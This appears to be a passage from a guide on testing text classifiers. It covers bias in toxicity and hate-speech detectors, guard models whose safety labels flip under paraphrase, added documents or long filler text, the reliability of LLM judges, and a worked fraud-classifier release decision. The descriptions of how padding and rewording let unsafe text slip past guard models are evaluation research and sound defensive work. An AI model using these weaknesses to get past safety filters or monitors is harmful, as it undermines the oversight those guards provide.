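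Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured how this affects accuracy on ordinary comments from the same collection. A DistilBERT classifier had an overall error rate of 5.35%. Its error rate was 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no group, 17 points higher for black people and 9 points higher for Muslims. The probability that it scored a random toxic comment that mentions no group above a random harmless comment that mentions black people was 0.76, compared with 0.94 when both comments were drawn from the whole set.

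These comparisons are between different comments, so part of the gap may be because comments about race are harder to judge. Unlike a flip rate, however, they measure how often the classifier is wrong on comments people actually wrote.

Surana also retrained the classifier with extra weight on examples from small groups. For harmless comments about gay people, the ranking measure improved from 0.80 to 0.92, but 4.3% of these comments now scored above 0.99 for toxicity, whereas none had before. This was only a handful of comments, but the same happened with comments about white people and Muslims. A platform that automatically removes posts with very high scores would have deleted harmless comments it had previously left alone. The average change in score would not have revealed this, so testers should also check the highest scores that harmless texts receive.

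*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used more than five million black-box queries to test commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw. It found that the services frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed hate expressed without slurs or explicit insults, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others.

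Platforms increasingly use general language models to classify messages. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of these models by inserting many group names into one sentence and calculating the variance of the scores. If the variance is high, the paper proposes showing the model all the versions together and instructing it to give them nearly equal probabilities, with small offsets so that the numbers are not identical. Low variance after this step shows that the model can follow the instruction, but it is not evidence of how the model would score one real message on its own. A tester should measure that separately, with one text per query.

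### Missing the word that reverses the label

A classifier that relies on hostile words near the name of a group will miss words that reverse their meaning. It would probably flag "No immigrant deserves to die" as hateful, because it has learned to associate the rest of the sentence with hate and does not account for "No".

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known test for reliance on such cues. They interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate and reviewed earlier research to list what a hate speech classifier should be able to do. *HateCheck* takes a similar approach to CheckList and has 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless texts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants".

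Some interviewees worried about *counter-speech*, in which someone quotes or describes a hateful statement to condemn it. The table shows the accuracy of two BERT classifiers and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Test | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Neutral statement about a group | Not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
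| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Condemnation that describes hate | Not hateful | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |

Perspective recognised almost every open expression of hatred, but it correctly labelled only 5 of the 133 texts in which a negation cancels the hate. SiftNinja did very well on those texts because it labelled nearly everything as harmless, including 92% of the openly hateful texts (first row). If tested only on the harmless texts, it would have looked like the best of the four classifiers.

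The second and third rows show the other failure. The first BERT classifier labelled 79% of neutral statements about groups as hateful, including "I live with two" followed by the name of a group. A tester who saw only that it caught 89% of open hatred would not know how much of that success depended on the group's name.

### Newer results on negated and quoted hate

The classifiers in that table are old, and some of these problems have become smaller. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used HateCheck to test three prompted language models without task-specific training, and averaged the results over several definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 wrongly labelled 8% of the neutral statements about groups as hateful. On negated hate, the error rate was 37% for Llama 3 and 22% for Flan-T5, compared with 87% or more for the two BERT classifiers and Perspective.

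Performance on quoted hate did not improve in the same way. Llama 3 mislabelled 94% of the condemnations that quoted a hateful statement, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Where the writer only described the statement, the error rates were 80%, 69% and 42%. These models seem to recognise a negation, which changes the meaning of the sentence itself, more easily than a writer's rejection of a complete hateful sentence they have quoted. Hartmann and colleagues also found that all five commercial services flagged too much counter-speech, so this failure affects products that companies use.

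Suites for other languages have had to change the tests as well as the words. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and leaves out tests of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with local experts choosing the target groups. Native speakers reviewed 16,415 texts, of which 13,579 passed. About 5% made no sense, either because of translation errors or because they didn't fit the local culture.

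The models that Ng and colleagues tested still did poorly on counter-speech and indirect hate, and worst on slang. An English test would have missed the slang problem. A company that uses one classifier in several countries therefore needs test pairs written in each language, including the ways its speakers insult and defend one another.

Reducing false alarms on harmless comments can make a classifier miss more toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT on Civil Comments using the basic form, without the extra weighting, of the method that had worked best on word overlap. Compared with cues from three simpler search methods, their cues made the classifier up to 6.1 percentage points more accurate on harmless comments and up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic ones, with both changes appearing for all eight groups. A tester who had measured only false alarms would have approved the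 new version without noticing that it missed more toxic comments.

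## Labels that change with wording or surrounding text

Changes in wording or surrounding text can also change a classifier's label when testers don't suspect any particular cue. For example, the label may change when someone rephrases a polite refusal or a program adds an encyclopedia passage next to a question, even though the correct label stays the same. Most of the evidence concerns guard models, which have to handle text on any subject. People can exploit this weakness to get past a filter, but ordinary users also trigger it by accident.

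### How a harmless edit moves a score

A classifier computes its score from the whole text, so almost any edit moves the score a little. The label can change because the shift is large or because the score was already close to the threshold. Shifts are easier to compare on the log-odds scale, where a score of 0.5 is zero. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 is a shift of 0.16, while a fall from 0.98 to 0.41 is a shift of 4.3, about 27 times as large.

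Small shifts are hard to avoid because some verdicts change even when the text does not. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, probably the close calls, two runs disagreed 32% of the time.

A label flip is more serious when the original score was confident, because the rewording has to change the score a lot and because the usual safeguard sends only uncertain cases to staff. If a rewording moves a message's score from 0.1 to 0.9, the software treats the two versions in opposite ways and staff review neither.

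### Six guard models and their paraphrases

In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos reported how six guard models responded to paraphrases. Each guard scored how likely a chatbot's answer was to be safe. One scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, so it labeled the second answer unsafe. The two aren't exact paraphrases, because the second implies that the user's request was unsafe, but both are harmless refusals.

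For the main test, the small language model Qwen 1.5 4B answered prompts from the hate speech detection dataset ToxiGen. It also paraphrased its answers and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos then grouped the answers by their original score. The table shows the share of answers in each group that had at least one paraphrase with a flipped label.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
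|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many answers each group held. The confidently safe group must have held at least 1,500 or so for a rate of 0.06% to be possible, but the confidently unsafe groups may have been tiny. For example, 5 flips among 14 answers would give 35.7%, and with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The rates are per answer and rise with the number of paraphrases, so they overstate the effect of a single rewording.

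### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Having a small model check its own paraphrases is risky. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Qwen accepted 57% of the pairs that people considered nearly equivalent and 10% of the others, so only 64% of the pairs it accepted were nearly equivalent. It reached the precision of over 90% cited in the paper's main text only at a much stricter setting, which rejected more than 93% of the nearly equivalent pairs.

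Precision would be higher on deliberate paraphrases, since most of them are presumably faithful. If 80% were faithful, the same acceptance rates would mean that about 4% of the paraphrases that passed the filter were unfaithful. With 15 independent paraphrases per answer after filtering, about half of the answers would still have at least one unfaithful paraphrase.

This could explain part of the difference between the groups. Distortion usually leaves a harmless sentence harmless, but it may remove what made a hateful one hateful. In one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard 3 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in." became "Prevent any unauthorized access." The paraphrase describes ordinary security, so the higher score may be right. In another, the score for a demand to seclude mentally disabled people from society rose from 0.26 to 0.87 after the paraphrase added that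 this was for their own protection. The demand is still objectionable, so the guard was wrong in this case.

The best evidence that the problem is real comes from another test by Pinneri and Louizos, which didn't depend on Qwen. It used refusals that people had written and checked, each placed after many different prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave all 19 reworded refusals an average score above 0.95, but 14 of them scored at least 0.79 lower than the original refusal after at least one prompt. Style explains little of this, since a pirate's "Ahoy, matey!" refusal was more stable than a plain "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that."

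The low flip rates for confidently safe answers also hold only for mild rewording. When Qwen rewrote answers in the style of Shakespeare, a pirate, a melodrama or a lawyer (a style some customers do use), the label flipped for between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe answers, depending on the guard.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For a set of paraphrases with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a program chooses one target $\hat{p}$, and training reduces the average distance from it:

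$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

The method needs no human labels, so its results depend heavily on the training target. Using the average score, the obvious choice, can teach the guard the wrong label. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a hateful answer the scores 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.98, where higher means safer. It correctly labels the first three as unsafe, but the average is 0.61, so training would teach it to label all five as safe.

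Averaging pushed scores upwards, and some guards no longer gave any answer a confidently unsafe score. These guards rarely changed their labels because they labelled too much as safe. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, also fell slightly.

The researchers therefore set the target according to how the scores are distributed on the log-odds scale. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is near the 25th percentile, which is 0.40 in the example. If a few score much lower, it is near the 75th percentile, and otherwise it is near the 40th. This stops a few high scores from raising the target when most scores are lower and so more cautious. It doesn't help if the guard recognises a hateful answer in only one wording out of five, because the target is then still high and training removes the one correct judgment.

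With this target, the flip rate averaged over the three score groups fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, went from 72.5% to 74.5%, but both ShieldGemma models still got fewer than half of the answers right.

The average overstates the fall in flips because it gives each group equal weight, however few answers the group holds. When the researchers split the answers at 0.5 instead, flips from "unsafe" became rarer in all six guards, but flips from "safe" became more common in five. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate of flips from "unsafe" fell from 59.1% to 50.0%, while the rate from "safe" rose from 0.54% to 1.59%. If 98% of answers scored as safe both before and after training, the share of all answers with a flip would have risen from 1.7% to 2.6%.

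Flip rates by score group can also improve without any change in the labels. *Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds value by a positive constant to make the scores better match how often the guard is right. It reduced ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate for confidently unsafe answers from 38.9% to zero. This division never changes a value's sign, so no score crossed 0.5 and every label stayed the same. The rate fell only because the scaling moved answers from one group to another. A tester comparing two versions of a classifier should therefore keep each answer in its original group.

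### Adding harmless documents

Many chatbots search for documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A guard model that receives the expanded prompt has to judge the same question surrounded by much more text. In October 2025, She et al. measured how the added text affected the judgments of three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guards.

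They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets. To test the models as input guards, they submitted each query alone and then with five Wikipedia passages found by a keyword search. To test them as output guards, they used 54,179 answers from eight language models. The guards judged each answer twice, once with the original query and once with the expanded one.

Adding the passages flipped labels in 10.9% of cases on average for input guards and 8.4% for output guards. Every query was harmful, so an input guard made an error whenever its label flipped from "unsafe" to "safe", and on average 72% of input flips went that way. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its label flipped on 24% of the queries, about nine in ten of them from "unsafe" to "safe", which raised the share of harmful queries it missed by roughly 19 percentage points.

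The answers came without correct labels, so the researchers labelled 150 output flips by hand, 30 for each guard. Overall, 64% of the flips were for the worse, with rates for individual guards ranging from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. The individual rates are rough because there were so few flips per guard.

A guard's stability on inputs was a poor predictor of its stability on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input guard and the least stable output guard. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on inputs and the most stable on outputs. A company that uses one model for both jobs has to test it on both.

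A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. For GPT-oss-20B as an output guard, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other output guards' rates changed even less. However, extra passages made the flips more harmful for some input guards. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips that were for the worse rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

Two simple remedies helped little. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved documents reduced flips in three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But in four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

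The expanded prompt also contained instructions to answer using the documents, so some of the flips attributed to "one passage" may come from those instructions. Testing a prompt with the instructions but no passage would have separated the two effects.

### Why added text weakens the evidence

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) offer an explanation for such failures. They placed short safe or unsafe texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length. Across 15 guard models and settings, the share of unsafe texts detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of safe texts labelled correctly fell by only about one point. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that four of the guards detected.

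| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 0.1% |

To test whether length alone lowered detection, Chen and colleagues filled the same space by repeating the unsafe text. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Detection depended mostly on the proportion of the whole text that was unsafe.

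They traced this inside six of the guards. A language model gives each part of its input a weight, called *attention*, when it computes its output. The unsafe passage was still complete in the longest texts, but it received only between a fifth and a third of the attention it received in the shortest, and it contributed less to the score. The model's preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank, and for many texts it reversed.

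Dilution may also explain why adding a single document had most of the effect in the experiments by She and colleagues. A 15-word query is all of the text when it stands alone, but only about 8% of it once a 170-word passage is added. Further passages can lower that share by at most another 8 percentage points.

One remedy that works with black-box access is to split long texts into chunks and have the guard check each one separately. Chen and colleagues did this, adjusting the chunk size to the length of the text, and improved the six guards' average results by 22% across five test sets. Chunking is weak where the meaning of one part of the text depends on another.

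### When context should change the label

She et al. assume that adding harmless documents doesn't change the correct label. This is reasonable for a clearly harmful request, but not for every text. A question about how to kill a process is harmless if the surrounding text is about software, and an answer that says only "Yes, do it as described above" can't be judged without the text above it. On 1,569 harmless queries, adding documents flipped about 14% of the input guards' labels, and two-thirds of these flips were corrections. Some of the corrections may have occurred because the documents made an ambiguous question clearer, but many probably came from the general push towards "safe".

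The choice of documents also matters. Searching an encyclopedia for a harmful query is likely to return passages on the same dangerous subject, which could change the correct label. Chen et al. discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several guards labeled unsafe. She et al. instead repeated their test with randomly chosen passages, which are unlikely to change what a query means. Flips became rarer for most guards but did not disappear, and Llama Guard 4 flipped more often as an input guard than it had with relevant passages. Documents that changed the correct label therefore can't explain all the flips.

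A test should also include context that ought to change the decision. In an example from *DailySafe* (2026), a study of safety in conversations with AI assistants, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request is the same in both versions, but only the lower vehicle fits. The researchers made 60 such pairs and tested four recent models. When a model had intervened in the dangerous version, it went along with the request in the safe version 70% to 83% of the time. Pairs like these would expose a guard that ignored everything except the last message, which tests that only add irrelevant documents would miss.

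### Newer guards and language models as judges

Rewording in English is now a small problem for the strongest general models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that read a user's request and an AI agent's log, then decide whether to block the agent's next action. They reworded the request in six ways, including typing errors and a very polite version, and left everything else unchanged. As a control, they changed only the spacing. For every general model, the share of decisions that flipped under rewording was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than in the control.

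The control mattered most for GPT-oss-120B, which changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed and between 12.4% and 14.9% when the wording changed. It is also one of the models She and colleagues tested, so some of the flips they recorded may have been random.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable guard in the study, may not have needed the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, the model's verdicts stayed the same on all 3,660 runs because the log contained enough information. This stability is good for users of this kind of guard, but it doesn't show how the model would respond if someone reworded the text it judges.

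Guards built specifically for this job did worse than general ones. ShieldAgent's flip rate was 3.5 points above the control for English rewordings and 10.5 points above it when the request was in Swahili. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion weights, the average flip rate under translation was 1.5 points above the control for French and 4.4 points above it for Amharic. Failures on single requests can be much more severe than these averages suggest. Translating a question about hotels in Paris into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

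Language models that judge other models' outputs have made similar but uneven progress. Weng and colleagues found that moving the exceptions in a safety policy to the front, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting flips from random variation. With such rewrites, the larger GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more verdicts than random variation would explain. But 31% of the flips it did make were on clear cases with equivalent policies, where its verdict should not have changed.

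The effect of rewording also depends on the type of label. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions. Beyond each judge's own random variation, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points for ratings from 1 to 5, but by only 3 to 6 points for choices between two answers. A developer can keep a prompted classifier's instructions fixed after release, but not customers' wording.

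*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges by altering the text being judged. The judges were more reliable on yes-or-no safety labels than on scores from 1 to 6. On most of the test sets, changes to spacing and indentation reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. Each test used only about ten texts, so a single text moves a result by about ten points. Layout is still worth testing because it is easy to vary and easy to overlook.

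The progress has not fully extended to the newest type of classifier, the typed decision model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models and seven language models on choosing the better of two answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may be justified, since an angry or fearful explanation can be less helpful than a calm one. Still, the decision models were more biased overall than the 2026 language models given the same pairs.

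Most of the edits mainly flipped verdicts the decision model had been unsure of, so its score can help identify decisions that need a second look. But models whose scores closely matched their accuracy on the original texts were not protected against bias. A score of 0.9 may mean that the model is right nine times out of ten on texts like those used to check it, but its accuracy at that score can be quite different on texts from angry customers.

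## From test results to a release decision

Once a test has found failures, someone has to judge how serious they are and decide what to do about them. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the steps. A bank receives 10,000 customer messages a day, and about 200 of them report fraud. A classifier gives each message a fraud score. Messages that score above 0.5 go to the fraud team, which replies within minutes, and the rest wait until the next day. On held-out messages, the classifier catches 94% of fraud reports and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

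### Freezing the system

The testers first fix everything that affects the output: the model version, the threshold and the *preprocessing* (any steps that clean or shorten a text before the model receives it). Preprocessing is easy to forget because it isn't part of the model. Some programs delete very common words, which may include "not". "I did not make this payment" then reaches the model as "I did make this payment", so no model could tell the two messages apart. The pairs must therefore pass through the same software that will process customers' messages.

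### Requirements and limits

Before writing any pairs, the team lists the changes that must alter the label and those that must not. The table shows five of the bank's requirements. A pair counts as a failure if the classifier labels the original message correctly and the altered one wrongly.

| Change to a fraud report | Correct label | Harm if the classifier fails | Highest acceptable failure rate |
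|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it ("That payment wasn't me") | Still fraud | The thief has another day to spend | 5% |
| Add typing errors or a language learner's phrasing | Still fraud | The same | 5% |
| Change the customer's name | Still fraud | The same, and some groups get worse service | 3% |
| Add earlier emails below it | Still fraud | The same | 5% |
| Make it harmless ("I did make this payment") | Not fraud | Staff read a message they didn't need to | 20% |

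The harm an error causes determines which edits to test and how strict each limit should be. Suppose a fraud report that waits until the next day costs the bank £300 on average, while a false alarm costs £3 of staff time. The bank can then tolerate many more false alarms than missed reports.

Writing the requirements also exposes decisions the bank has not made. A customer who asks "Is this text message really from you?" may have received a fraudulent message or may only be checking. Unless the bank decides which team should handle such questions, the people who write the pairs and those who review them will apply different rules.

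Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, applies the same principle to AI assistants in fields such as clinical research. The framework has separate tests for six categories of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. For example, an assistant might give fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small community sites, so testers check for bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in a characteristic such as the type of site. For harmful advice, they test both the content filter alone and the whole system with requests that the assistant should refuse. Features whose failure would do the most harm get the most tests. Zhou developed the framework around one assistant and has not evaluated it across several organisations. It also sets no limits, so each organisation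 has to choose its own.

The bank sets its limits before running the test. Once the results are in, a team with a release date to meet can often find a measure that looks acceptable. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a team that wanted a figure below 5% could report the four-point fall in accuracy and omit the 8% flip rate. Zhou adds that organisations need rules linking results to actions, such as blocking a release, because otherwise even a good test may change nothing.

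The bank also decides in advance to compare each limit with the upper end of the failure rate's 95% confidence interval, so a low rate on a handful of pairs is not enough to pass.

### Running the test and grouping the failures

The testers write each pair from a different real message, and reviewers who haven't seen the classifier's outputs check the labels. The results are as follows:

| Edit | Pairs | Failures | Failure rate | Upper end of interval | Limit |
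|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Typing errors or learner's phrasing | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 5% |
| Change the name | 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3% |
| Add earlier emails | 400 | 72 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 5% |
| Make harmless | 400 | 60 | 15.0% | 18.5% | 20% |

Three of the edits pass. The result for typing errors is inconclusive because the failure rate is below the limit but the interval extends above it. The same rate on 600 pairs would have passed. When a result is inconclusive, the bank's plan allows only one further batch of 600 new pairs, because each batch is another chance to pass by luck. The classifier fails on 20 of the new pairs, or 3.3%, and the upper end of the interval is 4.8%, so the typing-error edit passes.

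The classifier clearly fails the test that adds earlier emails to a message. The testers sort the pairs by length and find that 64 of the 72 failures come from the 100 pairs with more than 300 added words. The other 300 pairs produce only 8 failures, or 2.7%. All 64 of the long messages that failed scored below 0.05. A developer discovers that the preprocessing keeps only the last 300 words of a message, so the model never received the customer's report at the top of the long messages. The other 36 long messages passed only because their earlier emails also mentioned the fraud.

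### Six possible decisions

The pattern of failures matters as much as their number, because each decision suits a different pattern.

| Decision | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Release | Every edit meets its limit |
| Restrict the use | The failures occur in a kind of message that software can recognise in advance, such as long emails |
| Send some cases to people | The failures have uncertain scores, and staff have time to read every message with such a score |
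| Move the threshold | Most failures are just on the wrong side of it, and the opposite error costs less |
| Repair or retrain | The failures share a cause that the developer can change |
| Reject | Serious failures are common, confident and spread over many kinds of message, or the current process works better |

Moving the threshold is the easiest of these to try. On held-out messages, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce missed fraud reports from 12 to 6 a day and raise false alarms from 98 to 294. Catching six more reports would save £1,800 a day, and the 196 extra false alarms would cost £588. But a lower threshold would also produce more failures on the messages made harmless, where the failure rate is already close to its limit. Neither lowering the threshold nor having staff read every message that scores between 0.2 and 0.5 would help with the 64 long emails, because their scores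 are far too low.

Whether to reject a classifier depends partly on the alternative. If staff now sort messages by hand and miss 10% of fraud reports, a classifier that misses 6% may be an improvement despite its known faults.

The bank decides to use the classifier only for messages of up to 300 words and to have staff read longer ones until the developer repairs the preprocessing. Because the testers chose this limit after seeing the failures, they first confirm the low failure rate on new pairs.

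### Testing again after a repair

The developer changes the software to keep the first 300 words instead of the last. The old pairs now pass, since all of them have the report at the top. But some customers write their reply below the emails they quote, and the repaired software cuts off their reports instead. The developer can find this failure by testing new pairs with the report in different positions.

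Retraining creates a similar problem. If developers studied the failures or trained on them, they have fitted the new version to those pairs, so passing them proves little. Fresh pairs should come from new original messages. They should also cover every requirement, because a retrained model may fail on edits that the previous version handled well.

The old pairs are still useful for checking that a fault has not returned. Zhou recommends keeping a "frozen regression suite" of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the supporting documents change. For small changes to a prompt, Zhou suggests part of the suite may be enough. Running only part of it is risky for a prompted classifier because, as Weng and colleagues found, reordering the instructions can flip labels.

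Even with fresh pairs, the more versions the team tests, the more likely a poor one is to pass by luck, so the release record should state how many versions the team tested.

### Developer, buyer and outside assessor

What a test can establish depends partly on who runs it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates three terms that are easy to confuse:

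- *Testing* measures a specific characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure.
- *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification.
- *Validation* checks whether a system meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and how.

Submitting pairs is testing, and the results contribute to verification if the specification lists the edits the classifier must handle. The results contribute to validation only if the edits also reflect what the bank's customers write and what errors cost the bank. A classifier could pass every pair and still be the wrong product if many customers report fraud by sending a screenshot.

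NIST points out that a model's developer understands it well but rarely knows how end users will use it, and that end users, who know their requirements, lack the developer's technical insight.

| Tester | Main advantage | Possible response to a failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can inspect the model and its training data | Repair or retrain | May not know the buyer's customers, and wants to release |
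| Buyer with only an interface | Knows its own messages and the cost of errors | Restrict the use, send cases to staff, reject | Can't see the cause, and the supplier may change the model |
| Outside assessor | Has no stake in the release | Report the failure or withhold approval | Depends on others for access and for knowledge of the use |

If the bank had rented its classifier, it would have found that long emails fail, but it could not have read the code that shortens them. It could still have investigated the cause by moving the report from the top of each email to the bottom. If the failures had disappeared, the bank would have suspected that something was cutting off the beginning, and it could have removed the quoted emails itself before submitting a message. A buyer also needs a contract that lets it stay on the version it tested, or at least requires the supplier to announce changes.

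An outside assessor who receives no examples of customers' messages will have to use generic pairs, and may miss, for example, a problem with replies written below quoted emails. An organisation can keep testing independent without an outside firm. Zhou recommends dividing the work internally between developers, a separate validation group and experts in the field.

### A trial on live messages

The test doesn't measure how often each kind of message arrives. Before the repair, 64% of the pairs with long emails failed, but these failures might have affected one customer a day or fifty. The bank can find out with a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifier labels live messages and the bank records the labels without acting on them. Staff continue to sort the messages, so the classifier's mistakes don't affect anyone. Zhou recommends such trials for high-risk uses.

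Suppose the trial shows that long emails make up 3% of all messages and 3% of fraud reports. That is six fraud reports a day, and the unrepaired classifier would have missed about four of them. Having staff read all the long emails would add 300 messages a day to their work. The bank can compare the extra work its temporary restriction creates with the harm it prevents.

The trial also provides labels to compare the classifier's against, because staff are still reading every message. Staff will make some mistakes, so a second person should check any message on which they and the classifier disagree. After release, missed reports are much harder to find. If 12 of the 9,714 messages labelled "not fraud" each day are really fraud reports, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one of them. The bank can find more by checking messages that scored just below the threshold, but it still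 needs some random checks because fraud reports that the classifier confidently mislabels score much lower.

A shadow deployment doesn't replace the pairs, because each live message has only one sender's name and can't show whether another name would have changed the label. The trial also can't show how staff will behave once they rely on the classifier. Zhou suggests finding that out through a limited release with stopping rules set in advance. The bank might start with one branch's customers and stop if the fraud team falls behind.

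### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's July 2025 outline for a voluntary standard deliberately leaves out detailed instructions on testing methods, but is more specific about documentation. Under the outline, a report should explain what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, how certain the results are, how far they generalise, why the evaluators made their choices and how the results may become outdated. The bank, for instance, would record that it tested only English messages or that the pairs came from last year's emails.

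NIST later published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026, NIST AI 200-2), which sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework covers statistical machine learning models as well as language models, so it could apply to an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. NIST released it as an initial public draft in August 2026, accepted comments until 6 October, and seems not to have published a final version as of early December.

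The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Choosing the thresholds after seeing the results would not satisfy this rule. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its purpose, and may include trials in real-world conditions.

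*Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The wording before the July 2026 amendment requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. A customer's typing errors would arguably count. Tests on pairs are a natural way to show this resilience, but neither article requires them or sets a numerical limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

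These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the act in July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management was available.

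The bank's classifier would probably not count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that this exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The classifier could count as high-risk if the bank also used its labels to help decide who gets a loan. Even where the law doesn't apply, setting limits before the test is good practice.

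### Two published release reports

Two reports on guard models from late 2025 show what developers might disclose at release. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) test a guard model from the software company ServiceNow on 21 public datasets with about 62,800 examples, and on their own datasets. The version that answers without written reasoning caught 89% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Of the texts it flagged, 87% were unsafe.

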